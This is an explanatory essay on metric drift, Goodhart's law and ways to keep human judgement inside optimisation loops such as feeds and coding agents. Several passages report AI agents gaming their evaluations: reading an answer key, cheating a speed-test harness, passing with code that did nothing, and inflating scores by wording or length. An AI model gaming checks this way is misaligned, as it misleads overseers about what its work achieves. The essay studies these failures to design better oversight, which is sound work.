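# Keeping human judgement inside systems that optimise a metric

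## How a system that optimises a metric works, and how the metric drifts

An optimisation loop is a system that repeatedly acts, measures the result with a metric, and changes itself to raise the metric. Recommendation feeds, chatbots and coding agents all contain such loops. The metric is a number such as a count of clicks, an average rating or a test score, and engineers usually pick it because a computer can collect it easily and often. The intended outcome is what the designers and the people affected want from the system, and nobody can measure it in full. The number that the system optimises in its place is called the proxy metric.

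Metric drift is a growing gap between the proxy metric and the intended outcome while the system runs. In its worst form, overoptimisation, further gains on the proxy metric make the intended outcome worse. For example, a feed can get more clicks every week while leaving its readers worse informed, and nobody could tell this from the click count alone. Stakeholders (anyone who uses the system, runs it or is affected by it) can often see what the metric doesn't measure, which is the basic reason to include their judgement in the optimisation loop.

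### One turn of the loop

Each cycle consists of an action, a measurement, a score and an adjustment. In a content feed ranked by predicted clicks, the action is to show a user a list of posts. The platform logs which posts the user opens, but doesn't ask whether they were worth opening. It then scores the model by comparing the predicted chance of a click on each post with the log. The adjustment changes the model's parameters so that posts resembling the clicked ones rank higher next time.

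When a language model is trained on ratings, people rate some of its answers or pick the better of two. They cannot read every answer the model will produce in training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give. Training then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers.

An agent can rewrite a file of code or prompts without changing its own parameters. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a small example named autoresearch. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a blogger's walk-through of the code, the agent edits a training script, runs it for exactly five minutes and scores how well the resulting language model predicts text outside its training data. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it reverts it. That allows about 12 experiments an hour. Fortune (2026) reported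 that Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and in 700 experiments it found 20 changes that improved the training time. He then applied them to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This result is the best reason to believe the gain is real, because the agent had not tuned its edits against the larger model.

How a metric drifts depends largely on what the agent can access. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning tasks, gives the agent one solution file to edit and a read-only evaluator, so the agent cannot rewrite the scoring code. It can still access the correct answers, and only a written instruction forbids using them directly.

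### Proxy metrics that failed, and Goodhart's law

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reviews documented failures of metrics in and outside computing. One concerns a model that predicted strokes from medical records. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among its best predictors, which makes no medical sense. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the tests and left with the billing code for a stroke, rather than who had suffered one, so the model largely picked out people who use health care a lot.

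In the stroke case the proxy was wrong before anyone optimised it, but in other cases the pressure to raise the number caused the harm. Google took more hours of viewing on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, says this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching. The bank Wells Fargo treated cross-selling as a measure of long-term customer relationships, and when it pressed staff to cross-sell more, they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Essay-grading software used in at least 22 US states scores features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. Thomas and Uminsky chose these cases because they went wrong, so their review shows that the problem occurs in many settings but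 gives little evidence of how often. The YouTube claim rests heavily on Chaslot's account.

Goodhart's law is the usual name for this pattern, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in an encyclopedia entry, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), that he meant this as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases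 to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularities the law concerns are real, not spurious, but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data was collected. A proxy metric can therefore pass every check on past data and still fail in use.

### Four mechanisms

"Tends to collapse" leaves open how. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

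**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the proxy metric is a noisy measure of the goal. Suppose the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high score then selects for lucky noise as well as for the goal. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance, cases that score 4 have an average goal value of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets tall players who are less good than their height suggested. Selection still helps, but less than the score implies, and a designer who knows the size of the noise can discount for it.

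That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal (that is, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail), M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. The highest scorers are then mostly the cases with the largest errors, and pushing the score further does harm. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that ordinary regression is an unavoidable result of using an imperfect measure, and does not belong in a law about things going unexpectedly wrong. That objection seems fair when the errors are normally distributed, but much less convincing when they have thick tails.

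In the **extremal** case, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit. The reading predicts damage well until the wind passes that limit, after which the same reading can accompany far worse damage. Tests on ordinary cases don't reveal this failure, so it is harder to anticipate than regression.

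Drift is **causal** when the optimiser changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) does, that longer answers tend to be better because informative answers need more words. A reward model may then score length itself. Training on that score makes answers longer but no better, so length no longer correlates with quality.

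The last mechanism is **adversarial** and requires another party with its own goals. In the 2000s the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff there, kept patients waiting outside in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they were. Thomas and Uminsky take the case from a study by Bevan and Hood. The survey figure is the most useful part for a designer because it came from the people the target was supposed to serve.

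### What happens in agent loops

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a project in which several of these failures occurred. Self-improving agents looked for defects in code repositories, and a language model judged their work. One agent read the answer key. The developers found out by accident, because their tests included a case that no agent could pass without cheating, and the cheating runs passed it. In another run, a change that broke no rule raised the score entirely through wording, while the agent's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

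The judge was also unreliable. Its developers tuned its prompt on 15 directories until it exactly matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full suite of 54 repositories the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time. The developers used human judgement to tune the judge, but on a sample too small to show how often it would differ from human labels elsewhere.

*SpecBench* (2026) reprints in its appendix a study of three frontier models in five agent set-ups. The agents could see one set of evaluations but not a second, more realistic set. On KernelBench, where the task is to speed up small programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved scores on the visible evaluations but not on the real tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the share was 46.8%. Some of those optimisations may have been merely useless, so the figures measure drift in general rather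 than overoptimisation alone.

Selecting agents by score does not always make them game the metric more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a numeric grade to select rewritten agents, then tested the survivors on kernel tasks outside the selection benchmark. With 38 cases per agent, the starting agent gamed its speed measurement in 55% of cases, a later one in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. The researchers could not say which rewrites caused the fall.

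### Three problems that share the name drift

People who run such systems use "drift" for three different problems, and a repair for one can be wasted on another.

**The system exploits the proxy.** In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that rewrites code for graphics processors, with claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Import AI (2025) reported that some of the results were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana apologised and said it had made the test harness more robust, in a correction that appears above the original story in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* also changed its test after its maintainers found, among other tricks, generated code that did nothing and passed because of the way the test reused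 memory. Changing the measurement was the right kind of repair in both cases, because collecting more scores from the faulty tests would have fixed nothing.

**The world changes.** Goodhart distinguishes this from the effect of targeting. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened the old monetary relationships whatever the central banks had targeted. The same problem arises in a feed ranked by clicks when its audience changes or a crisis alters what people need to read. Making the metric harder to game doesn't help, because nobody has gamed it. The designers need new data to re-estimate how the proxy metric relates to the intended outcome.

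**People's aims change.** A metric may measure exactly what it did before, but people no longer want that. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, comes closest to this problem when he lists unknown, incoherent or conflicting goals as a separate cause of failure. If the members of a committee hold incompatible goals, there may be no metric that correlates positively with all of them. His remedy is structured discussion and, often, compromise. He writes about goals that people never settled, but a goal they have since revised leaves the designer in much the same position. More data about the old goal will not help, so somebody has to ask people again what they want.

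Engineers can partly distinguish these causes by freezing the system, so that it stops adjusting itself, and continuing to measure the gap. If the gap stops growing, the system was probably exploiting the metric. If it keeps growing, they can ask the same people to judge old outputs again, with the original circumstances described. Different verdicts suggest that aims have changed, while the same verdicts suggest that the world has. The test is rough because raters are inconsistent and outsiders who buy fake clicks or reviews will keep gaming a frozen ranking.

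### Where people can enter

Human judgement can enter the loop at five places. The examples in the table are for a click feed.

| Place | What people decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | What the system is for, and which metrics stand for it | Readers and editors add "was this worth your time?" to the click count |
| Rating outputs | How good particular outputs are | Users score a random sample of the posts they saw |
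| Reviewing cases | What happened in a case, with its circumstances in view (contextual review) | A specialist examines why one teenager's feed filled up with diet videos |
| Approving changes | Whether a planned change goes ahead; a point where it cannot do so until named people approve it is a gate | Named reviewers must sign off a new ranking model |
| Auditing results | Whether the metric still tracks the intended outcome | Outside researchers compare clicks with a yearly survey of readers |

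Thomas and Uminsky want stakeholders involved at the first of these places, when designers develop the metric. They recommend using qualitative accounts alongside several metrics because no one can list in advance everything that users will experience. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, focus more on later stages. For a platform that optimises engagement, they propose a periodic review in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users would ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices as a model for controlling changes. It calls for a plan, written in advance, that sets out what modifications will follow deployment and how to validate them. They also want independent reviewers to check periodically whether a metric still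 measures what it should. Both works give reasons for their proposals, but neither tests whether a loop built this way drifts less.

A place in the table does not guarantee any influence. Human judgement is a human component of the loop when the designers have defined four things: what people see, how often the system's operators ask them, what their answers can change, and how their errors are measured. Judgement that the designers may consult or ignore, with no fixed effect on the loop, is external input. For example, a panel of forty readers might report every month on the quality of a feed. If the report goes to a product team that reads it when there is time, the panel is external input, however good its advice. The panel becomes a human component if a quality rating below an agreed level blocks the next ranking change, and if the operators slip in posts with known faults to measure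 how many the panel notices.

Clicks fail these tests, though they come from people and constantly steer the system. A click has a fixed effect, but nobody has asked the user for a judgement, and no one measures how often a click differs from what the user would say on reflection. A page's design can also steer the user's choice, so a click may partly reflect the design. Thomas and Uminsky cite a survey that found 1,818 "dark patterns", design tricks that obstruct or mislead users, on 1,254 of about 11,000 shopping sites.

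## Deciding whether people should be a working part of the loop

A human component costs money and slows the system down, so designers need a reason to prefer it to a better metric or an occasional outside report. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the most exact reason, using a mathematical model, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They prove that under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising any fixed metric that leaves something out will eventually do harm. They also prove that a person who keeps revising the metric can produce steady gains instead. Both proofs assume an idealised world, so their value to a designer depends on how closely the real loop resembles it.

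### How an incomplete metric does harm

In the model, the state of the world has L attributes, all of which people value. Utility, U, is a single number for how good a state is, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. The designer cannot list everything that people value, so the proxy metric covers only J of the L attributes, with J < L. An optimiser changes the state step by step to raise the proxy. A resource limit rules out states in which every attribute is very high. In a feed, the limited resources are the reader's attention and screen space.

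While there are spare resources, the optimiser can raise the proxy without hurting anything else. Once they run out, it can raise the proxy only by taking resources from the attributes the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the process would not have finished.

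This might be tolerable if the lowest values aren't very bad. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Optimising the proxy then eventually brings utility down to or below any given level, whatever the algorithm and whichever J attributes the proxy includes. If the compactness condition fails, harm is no longer guaranteed, because an optimiser can then maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

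The compactness condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Trades that were worth making at the start become bad later, but nothing in a fixed proxy stops the optimiser from making them.

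### The feed example in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed with four attributes: ad revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The designers put only A and B in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that the feed starts out with diverse content and a healthy community but little ad revenue, and that no value can fall below zero, which the original example does not state.

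| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |

The proxy rises in every row of the table, while utility rises by 4 and then falls back to where it started. Someone who stops the optimiser at the middle row keeps that gain, which leaves utility at 20, the highest the resource limit allows. Someone who first looks at the bottom row finds the proxy at seven times its starting value and readers no better off than before. If nobody looks, the optimiser continues until A and B are each about 7.1 and C and D are zero, where utility is about 14.1. Utility stops falling there because C and D cannot go below zero. The unlimited loss in the theorem requires attributes that can fall much further.

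Being slightly late reduces utility only a little in this example. At A = B = 6, with C and D at about 3.7, utility is still about 19.5. The loss grows quickly after that.

In the general result, a person looks at the state at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. The person should build the proxy from the J attributes that have the highest sensitivity at that moment. Resources then move from attributes that matter less at the margin to attributes that matter more, so any small gain in the proxy also increases utility. This holds only in a neighbourhood of the state the person looked at, so the person has to choose again before the system leaves that neighbourhood.

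In the feed, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start that gives 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so A + B really is the right proxy at that point. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal and the person should stop. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the order has reversed, and the right proxy is C + D, which would bring utility back up towards 20. The original metric was a good choice that stopped being one, and nothing in the metric itself showed when. (In a real community the damage may not be reversible, as it is in the model.)

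### What the guarantee assumes

The person in the model sees the whole state, including the attributes the proxy omits, and knows which attributes matter most in that state. This is a lot to assume about community well-being, which the example leaves out of the proxy because it is hard to measure. In the feed, a ranking would be enough, since readers would only have to recognise that more diversity is now worth more than more clicks. But a wrong ranking does harm. If the person at (1, 1, 7, 7) set the proxy to C + D, the optimiser would drive revenue and engagement quality to zero, and utility would fall from 16 to about 14.1.

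The guarantee also needs an efficient optimiser, meaning one that reduces diversity only as far as it must to raise revenue or engagement. Without this premise, the optimiser could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so running it for any length of time can leave people worse off. The best guaranteed result is then a gain of zero, from switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising" and add the efficiency premise to get past it. A designer can't just assume that a real system is efficient, and has to find out whether it destroys things it doesn't need to.

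Speed also matters, because between two checks the system must stay within the range where the proxy still works. An optimiser that runs twice as fast therefore needs checks twice as often. Experiments on repeated retraining would have to determine how often that is in practice.

Finally, the optimiser must leave the person free to change the proxy. Both people and machines can obstruct this. A product team whose bonuses depend on clicks has a reason to delay a new metric, even if the software would accept it immediately.

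The model also assumes that people value every attribute in the proxy and that each is measured without error. It therefore covers metrics that leave things out, but not metrics that give false readings. Sakana's faulty speed test gave false readings, and revising the list of attributes would not have fixed it.

### Limiting the optimiser instead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest limiting side effects as an alternative to repeated human judgement. If the optimiser must keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But it is hard to make a system leave a large set of unlisted attributes unchanged, and they expect this to remain hard.

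The restriction can also rule out most of the benefit. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the feed has no spare resources, so with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement quality cannot rise and utility stays at 16. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where resources are left over, the same rule would let the system reach (5, 5, 5, 5).

Combining the two methods removes this problem. At each step, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the optimiser holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could first trade diversity for revenue to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), with utility 18, and then trade well-being for engagement quality to reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Neither step can overshoot, so the timing of the checks matters much less. In the model, this procedure converges to the best possible state, but it needs both human judgement and control of side effects.

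A different limit applies to the optimiser's capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe, which they define as a result below a safety threshold set no higher than the value people had before they used the agent. Specifying a safe objective would take an impractically large amount of information. Random behaviour is safe under their conditions because serious damage takes competence. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

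The feed shows the same pattern on a small scale, since a weak optimiser that could get no further than about the middle row would have done only good. But the theorem concerns agents that know their environment very well, so it is weaker evidence about an ordinary recommendation system. Somebody also has to judge what the "right amount" is.

### Disputed goals, outsiders and responsibility

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single designer with settled preferences, and they leave combining several people's preferences to later work. Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) starts from the fact that people disagree. He gives two reasons for putting a person in an automated system. The person can notice and correct misbehaviour, as when a credit-scoring system rejects an adult because of a mistyped age and a human spots the mistake from the applicant's photograph. The person can also be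 held responsible for harm, and so has an incentive to prevent it.

Rahwan thinks human oversight is enough when everyone shares the goal, as with an autopilot that has to land a plane safely, but not for a news feed that influences the politics of millions of citizens or software that controls millions of cars. In those cases, society has to agree on which trade-offs it accepts, such as between security and privacy, and on who gains and who loses. For example, cars that put their passengers' safety first may endanger pedestrians. He calls human oversight combined with such an agreement, and with monitoring of whether the system keeps to it, society-in-the-loop.

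Rahwan proposes this but does not test it. By then, he and his co-authors had collected more than 30 million decisions about driverless-car dilemmas through a public survey, which he hoped would help regulators and carmakers. The survey is external input because no carmaker has to act on it.

*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) also considers people who suffer harms that the objective ignores, which economists call externalities. In one example, a company gives employees fixed time slots at the water cooler to reduce waiting. Although the employees work there, they count as outsiders because the objective leaves out their goals. The slots cut down on informal conversation, which can damage trust and eventually the productivity that management wanted. The paper's solution adds a term to the objective for every pair of employees, with a benefit if the two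 share a slot and a penalty if they don't. The company then adjusts these values using the employees' reported satisfaction and their teams' output.

They attribute such failures to ignorance, error or a preference for short-term gains, and the case for asking people is stronger for some of these causes than for others. The water-cooler scheme failed through ignorance, and the employees could have told management what was missing. Their example of error is a hiring model trained on biased past decisions. A rejected applicant sees only one refusal, not the pattern, so the fix is a rule that no group's hiring rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's. Their example of short-term gains is a sales campaign whose discounts lead customers to stockpile and wait for the next offer. Management may well know this already, in which case asking customers helps only if their answers can restrict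 the campaign.

These cases are illustrations and include no data on whether the repairs work. Nokhiz and colleagues accept that their method does not resolve conflicts between values and that finding every stakeholder remains difficult. The new terms are also proxies, so they can drift from what they are meant to measure, like any other metric.

Responsibility is the subject of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant the account to apply more widely. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

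- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment.
- **Tracing:** it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

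Having a person in the loop is not enough to satisfy either condition. An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on affects the outcome but has no real control over it. Control also does not require someone to approve every action, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that highly autonomous systems can and should remain under human control.

A feed fails the tracking condition if its operators have good reasons to worry about misinformation but the ranking cannot change in response. It fails the tracing condition if the manager who signs off a new model has no idea what it will do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that a system can track the nearest reasons perfectly and still fail to track more distant ones. A system that raises clicks exactly as instructed but defeats the purpose of the instruction fails in this way. The two conditions help a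 designer decide what a human component must be able to do, but they are not evidence that the component will reduce drift.

### The case against a human component

People are slow compared with the systems they supervise. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that involving a human guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes operators as having incomplete information, too little time and a tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes. At the pace of Karpathy's agent, a reviewer who needed twenty minutes for each edit could check only about a quarter of them. People are also inconsistent, so a component built on their judgement adds its own errors. These are good arguments against asking a person to approve every step, but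 they have less force against using human judgement to set the objective or approve a release, which happen far less often.

Automated methods may also do the work better. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents, built from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false belief. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received a score on three to five public benchmarks, and repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

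Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

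Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers handed in an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, according to the same summary.

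The study also leaves people in charge of the objective. Researchers chose the ten behaviours and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before admitting a benchmark. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. Another version of the paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result better.

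Even with this care, the ability to follow instructions, which was not part of the agents' score, seems to have suffered. It counted only in a pass-or-fail check at the end. It fell in all ten main runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check because it could only detect drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. No single drop is statistically clear, but a drop in every run is hard to ignore. It is also what we would expect from the feed model when the proxy leaves out an attribute.

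Another experiment is relevant to whether systems need so many human ratings. Agents built from a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, they closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Llama 2-Chat, an older model from Meta, had used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. The agents used far less data, but they optimised the same kind of automated audit that measured the result, and that audit covered only the ten behaviours.

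The outlook is worse for work without good benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, and that its results can therefore contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss. If that is right, such tasks still need judgement when automated, but adding a human reviewer does not guarantee that anyone will find the errors.

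The objection about independence applies even if the people are fast and accurate. Once their judgements steer the system, the system adapts to them, and a good rating no longer provides separate evidence that the system is good. Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from the agents but then used it to choose which methods to test further, so they stopped counting it as the final test. They relied instead on Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations, because they had not used its results to select anything. Reviewers can also lose their independence by helping to choose the metric, which gives them a reason to defend it, or by taking pay from the operator, which gives them a reason to be agreeable.

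A regulator or a university team outside the loop avoids much of this, but the operator can ignore what it finds. Designers can get some of the benefits of both arrangements by keeping a held-out panel, whose members check the system but never tune it. The objection is a good reason to keep some human judges out of the optimisation, but not all of them.

### Conditions that favour each choice

A human component is worth including when the metric omits something important that could get much worse, and some group of people can notice the decline before most of the damage is done. Their judgement must also be able to change or stop the system. A panel of readers could meet these conditions for a feed whose ranking model changes once a month. If the goal itself is in dispute, or the harm falls on outsiders, the group has to include the people who would be harmed.

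Limits on the optimiser suit cases where nobody can judge its effects quickly enough. Some harms from a feed, for example, may take years to appear, so a monthly panel would miss them. The operators can then slow the system down, restrict what it may change or stop it well before the metric reaches its maximum. They give up some of the gain in the metric, and how much they give up depends on how much of it came at the expense of the attributes they are protecting.

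The case for automation is strongest when several well-checked tests capture most of the goal and mistakes are easy to undo. One example is making a program run faster without changing its output. People still have to choose the tests and look for losses that the tests don't measure, but asking them to approve each attempt would mostly waste their time.

External input is enough when the stakes are low, or when the operators will probably act on a critical report without being forced to. It is also better when the main question is whether the operator is measuring honestly, since reviewers inside the loop are badly placed to judge that. Many systems will need both an outside audit and people inside the loop, because the two do different jobs.

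Sometimes nobody can see the omitted attributes, nothing limits the side effects, and the optimiser may destroy things for negligible gains. In the model, the right choice is then to switch the system off at once, so a designer in that position should not start the loop.

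## Choosing whose judgement counts and how to combine it

People who judge the same system often disagree. A feed's readers may want more variety, while the people who post on it want more exposure and its moderators want less abuse. Designers therefore have to decide whom to ask and how to turn conflicting answers into one decision. They can do this in five steps:

1. List everyone who uses or runs the system, and everyone it affects.
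2. Decide what each group is competent to judge.
3. Choose a method of asking.
4. Combine the answers by a rule chosen before anyone has seen them.
5. Record whom the decision overruled, and why.

The order matters because no voting rule can protect a group that nobody listed.

### Listing the stakeholders

Designers who start from problems they already know tend to overlook people unlike themselves. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) reviewed how large platforms had changed their recommender systems to serve values such as diversity and well-being. Typically, engineers noticed a problem, collected labelled examples of it and adjusted the ranking. They seldom involved users or other stakeholders, so problems visible to the designers and their social circles got attention first.

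Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, list types of stakeholders for recommender systems. The last column of the table applies these types to a feed.

| Type | Who they are | In a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | People who receive the recommendations | Readers |
| Providers | People who create or stand behind the items | People and publishers who post |
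| Upstream | People who depend on the providers | A photographer whose pictures a publisher uses |
| Downstream | People affected by what consumers do with the items | The children of a parent who reads health advice |
| System | The organisation that runs the platform | The company and its staff |
| Third parties | Outsiders with an interest in how it works | An election regulator |

Most of these people will not appear in usage data, since typical recommendation datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except consumers. Burke and colleagues also cite research in which practitioners had little freedom to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable.

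A group can also be left out because the harm it suffers is hard to measure. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex, but not for disability. A speaker in *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, said that advocates who asked why were told disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

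### What each group can judge

People affected by a system have a claim to be heard, but they are not necessarily good judges of every part of it. For example, someone reading a feed can tell whether a post was worth their time, but often can't tell whether its medical claims are true. A doctor can check those claims but has no special authority over how much medical news the feed should carry.

Experts are most useful early, when developers decide what to measure. At the National Academies workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that developers often leave domain experts out of this decision and end up with misleading evaluations. He wants experts to help define success before anyone builds the tool.

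Some questions have no answer that an expert could calculate, such as how much further a volunteer should drive so that food reaches a poorer neighbourhood. The people who bear the burdens and receive the benefits have the best claim to decide.

### Choosing how to ask

Interviews suit the start of a project, when designers don't yet know which questions matter. But they take a long time, and the interviewer decides how to interpret the answers. Surveys reach far more people, but usually offer only the options the designers thought of. Pairwise choices, in which a person picks the better of two cases, are easy to make and to turn into a model, but they show only what people prefer among the cases they saw.

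Deliberation gives people information and time to think before they answer. Stray and colleagues point to arguments from political philosophy and bioethics that the resulting judgements are better than immediate ones. For example, many people watch more television than they later think was good for them. A platform could show users a summary of their past month and ask how well it matched their goals. Deliberation takes more of each person's time, so it suits a few important questions better than thousands of small ones.

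### The food-donation study

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, combined several of these methods over a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops with surplus food call the non-profit, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher placed more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance.

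The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Everyone except the staff had answered an email to the non-profit's contacts. All but one were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers. The clients who eat the food took no part, because they generally knew nothing about how it reached them and the non-profit had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Clients' lack of knowledge about deliveries is a fair reason not to ask them about routes, but they would know best whether the food met their needs. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients and recruit more people from minorities later.

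Earlier interviews had supplied the factors for the algorithm to consider, such as travel time, local poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions that described two possible recipients and asked which should get the donation. From these answers, software estimated how much weight the person gave each factor. (The next section explains these pairwise preference models.) Fifteen people also wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor. They then compared their rule with the learned model on 50 new pairs and chose the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

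People's answers depended on how they were asked. One staff member's pairwise choices favoured practical matters such as travel time, while her written rule favoured poverty and income. She kept the model learned from her choices because it was closer to how she had to work. A man from a recipient organisation distrusted his case-by-case answers and kept his written rule, although it predicted only 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. A designer who uses only one method could mistake its effect on the answers for a person's settled opinion.

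For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a points system called the Borda rule combined the rankings. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. Their average proposal gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With three staff members and six donors, each staff member's vote counted about eight times as much as a donor's. The system showed the top twelve recipients to a dispatcher, who made the final choice.

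*WeBuildAI* reports a test on 1,760 past donations, which compares the algorithm's choices with those the dispatchers had made.

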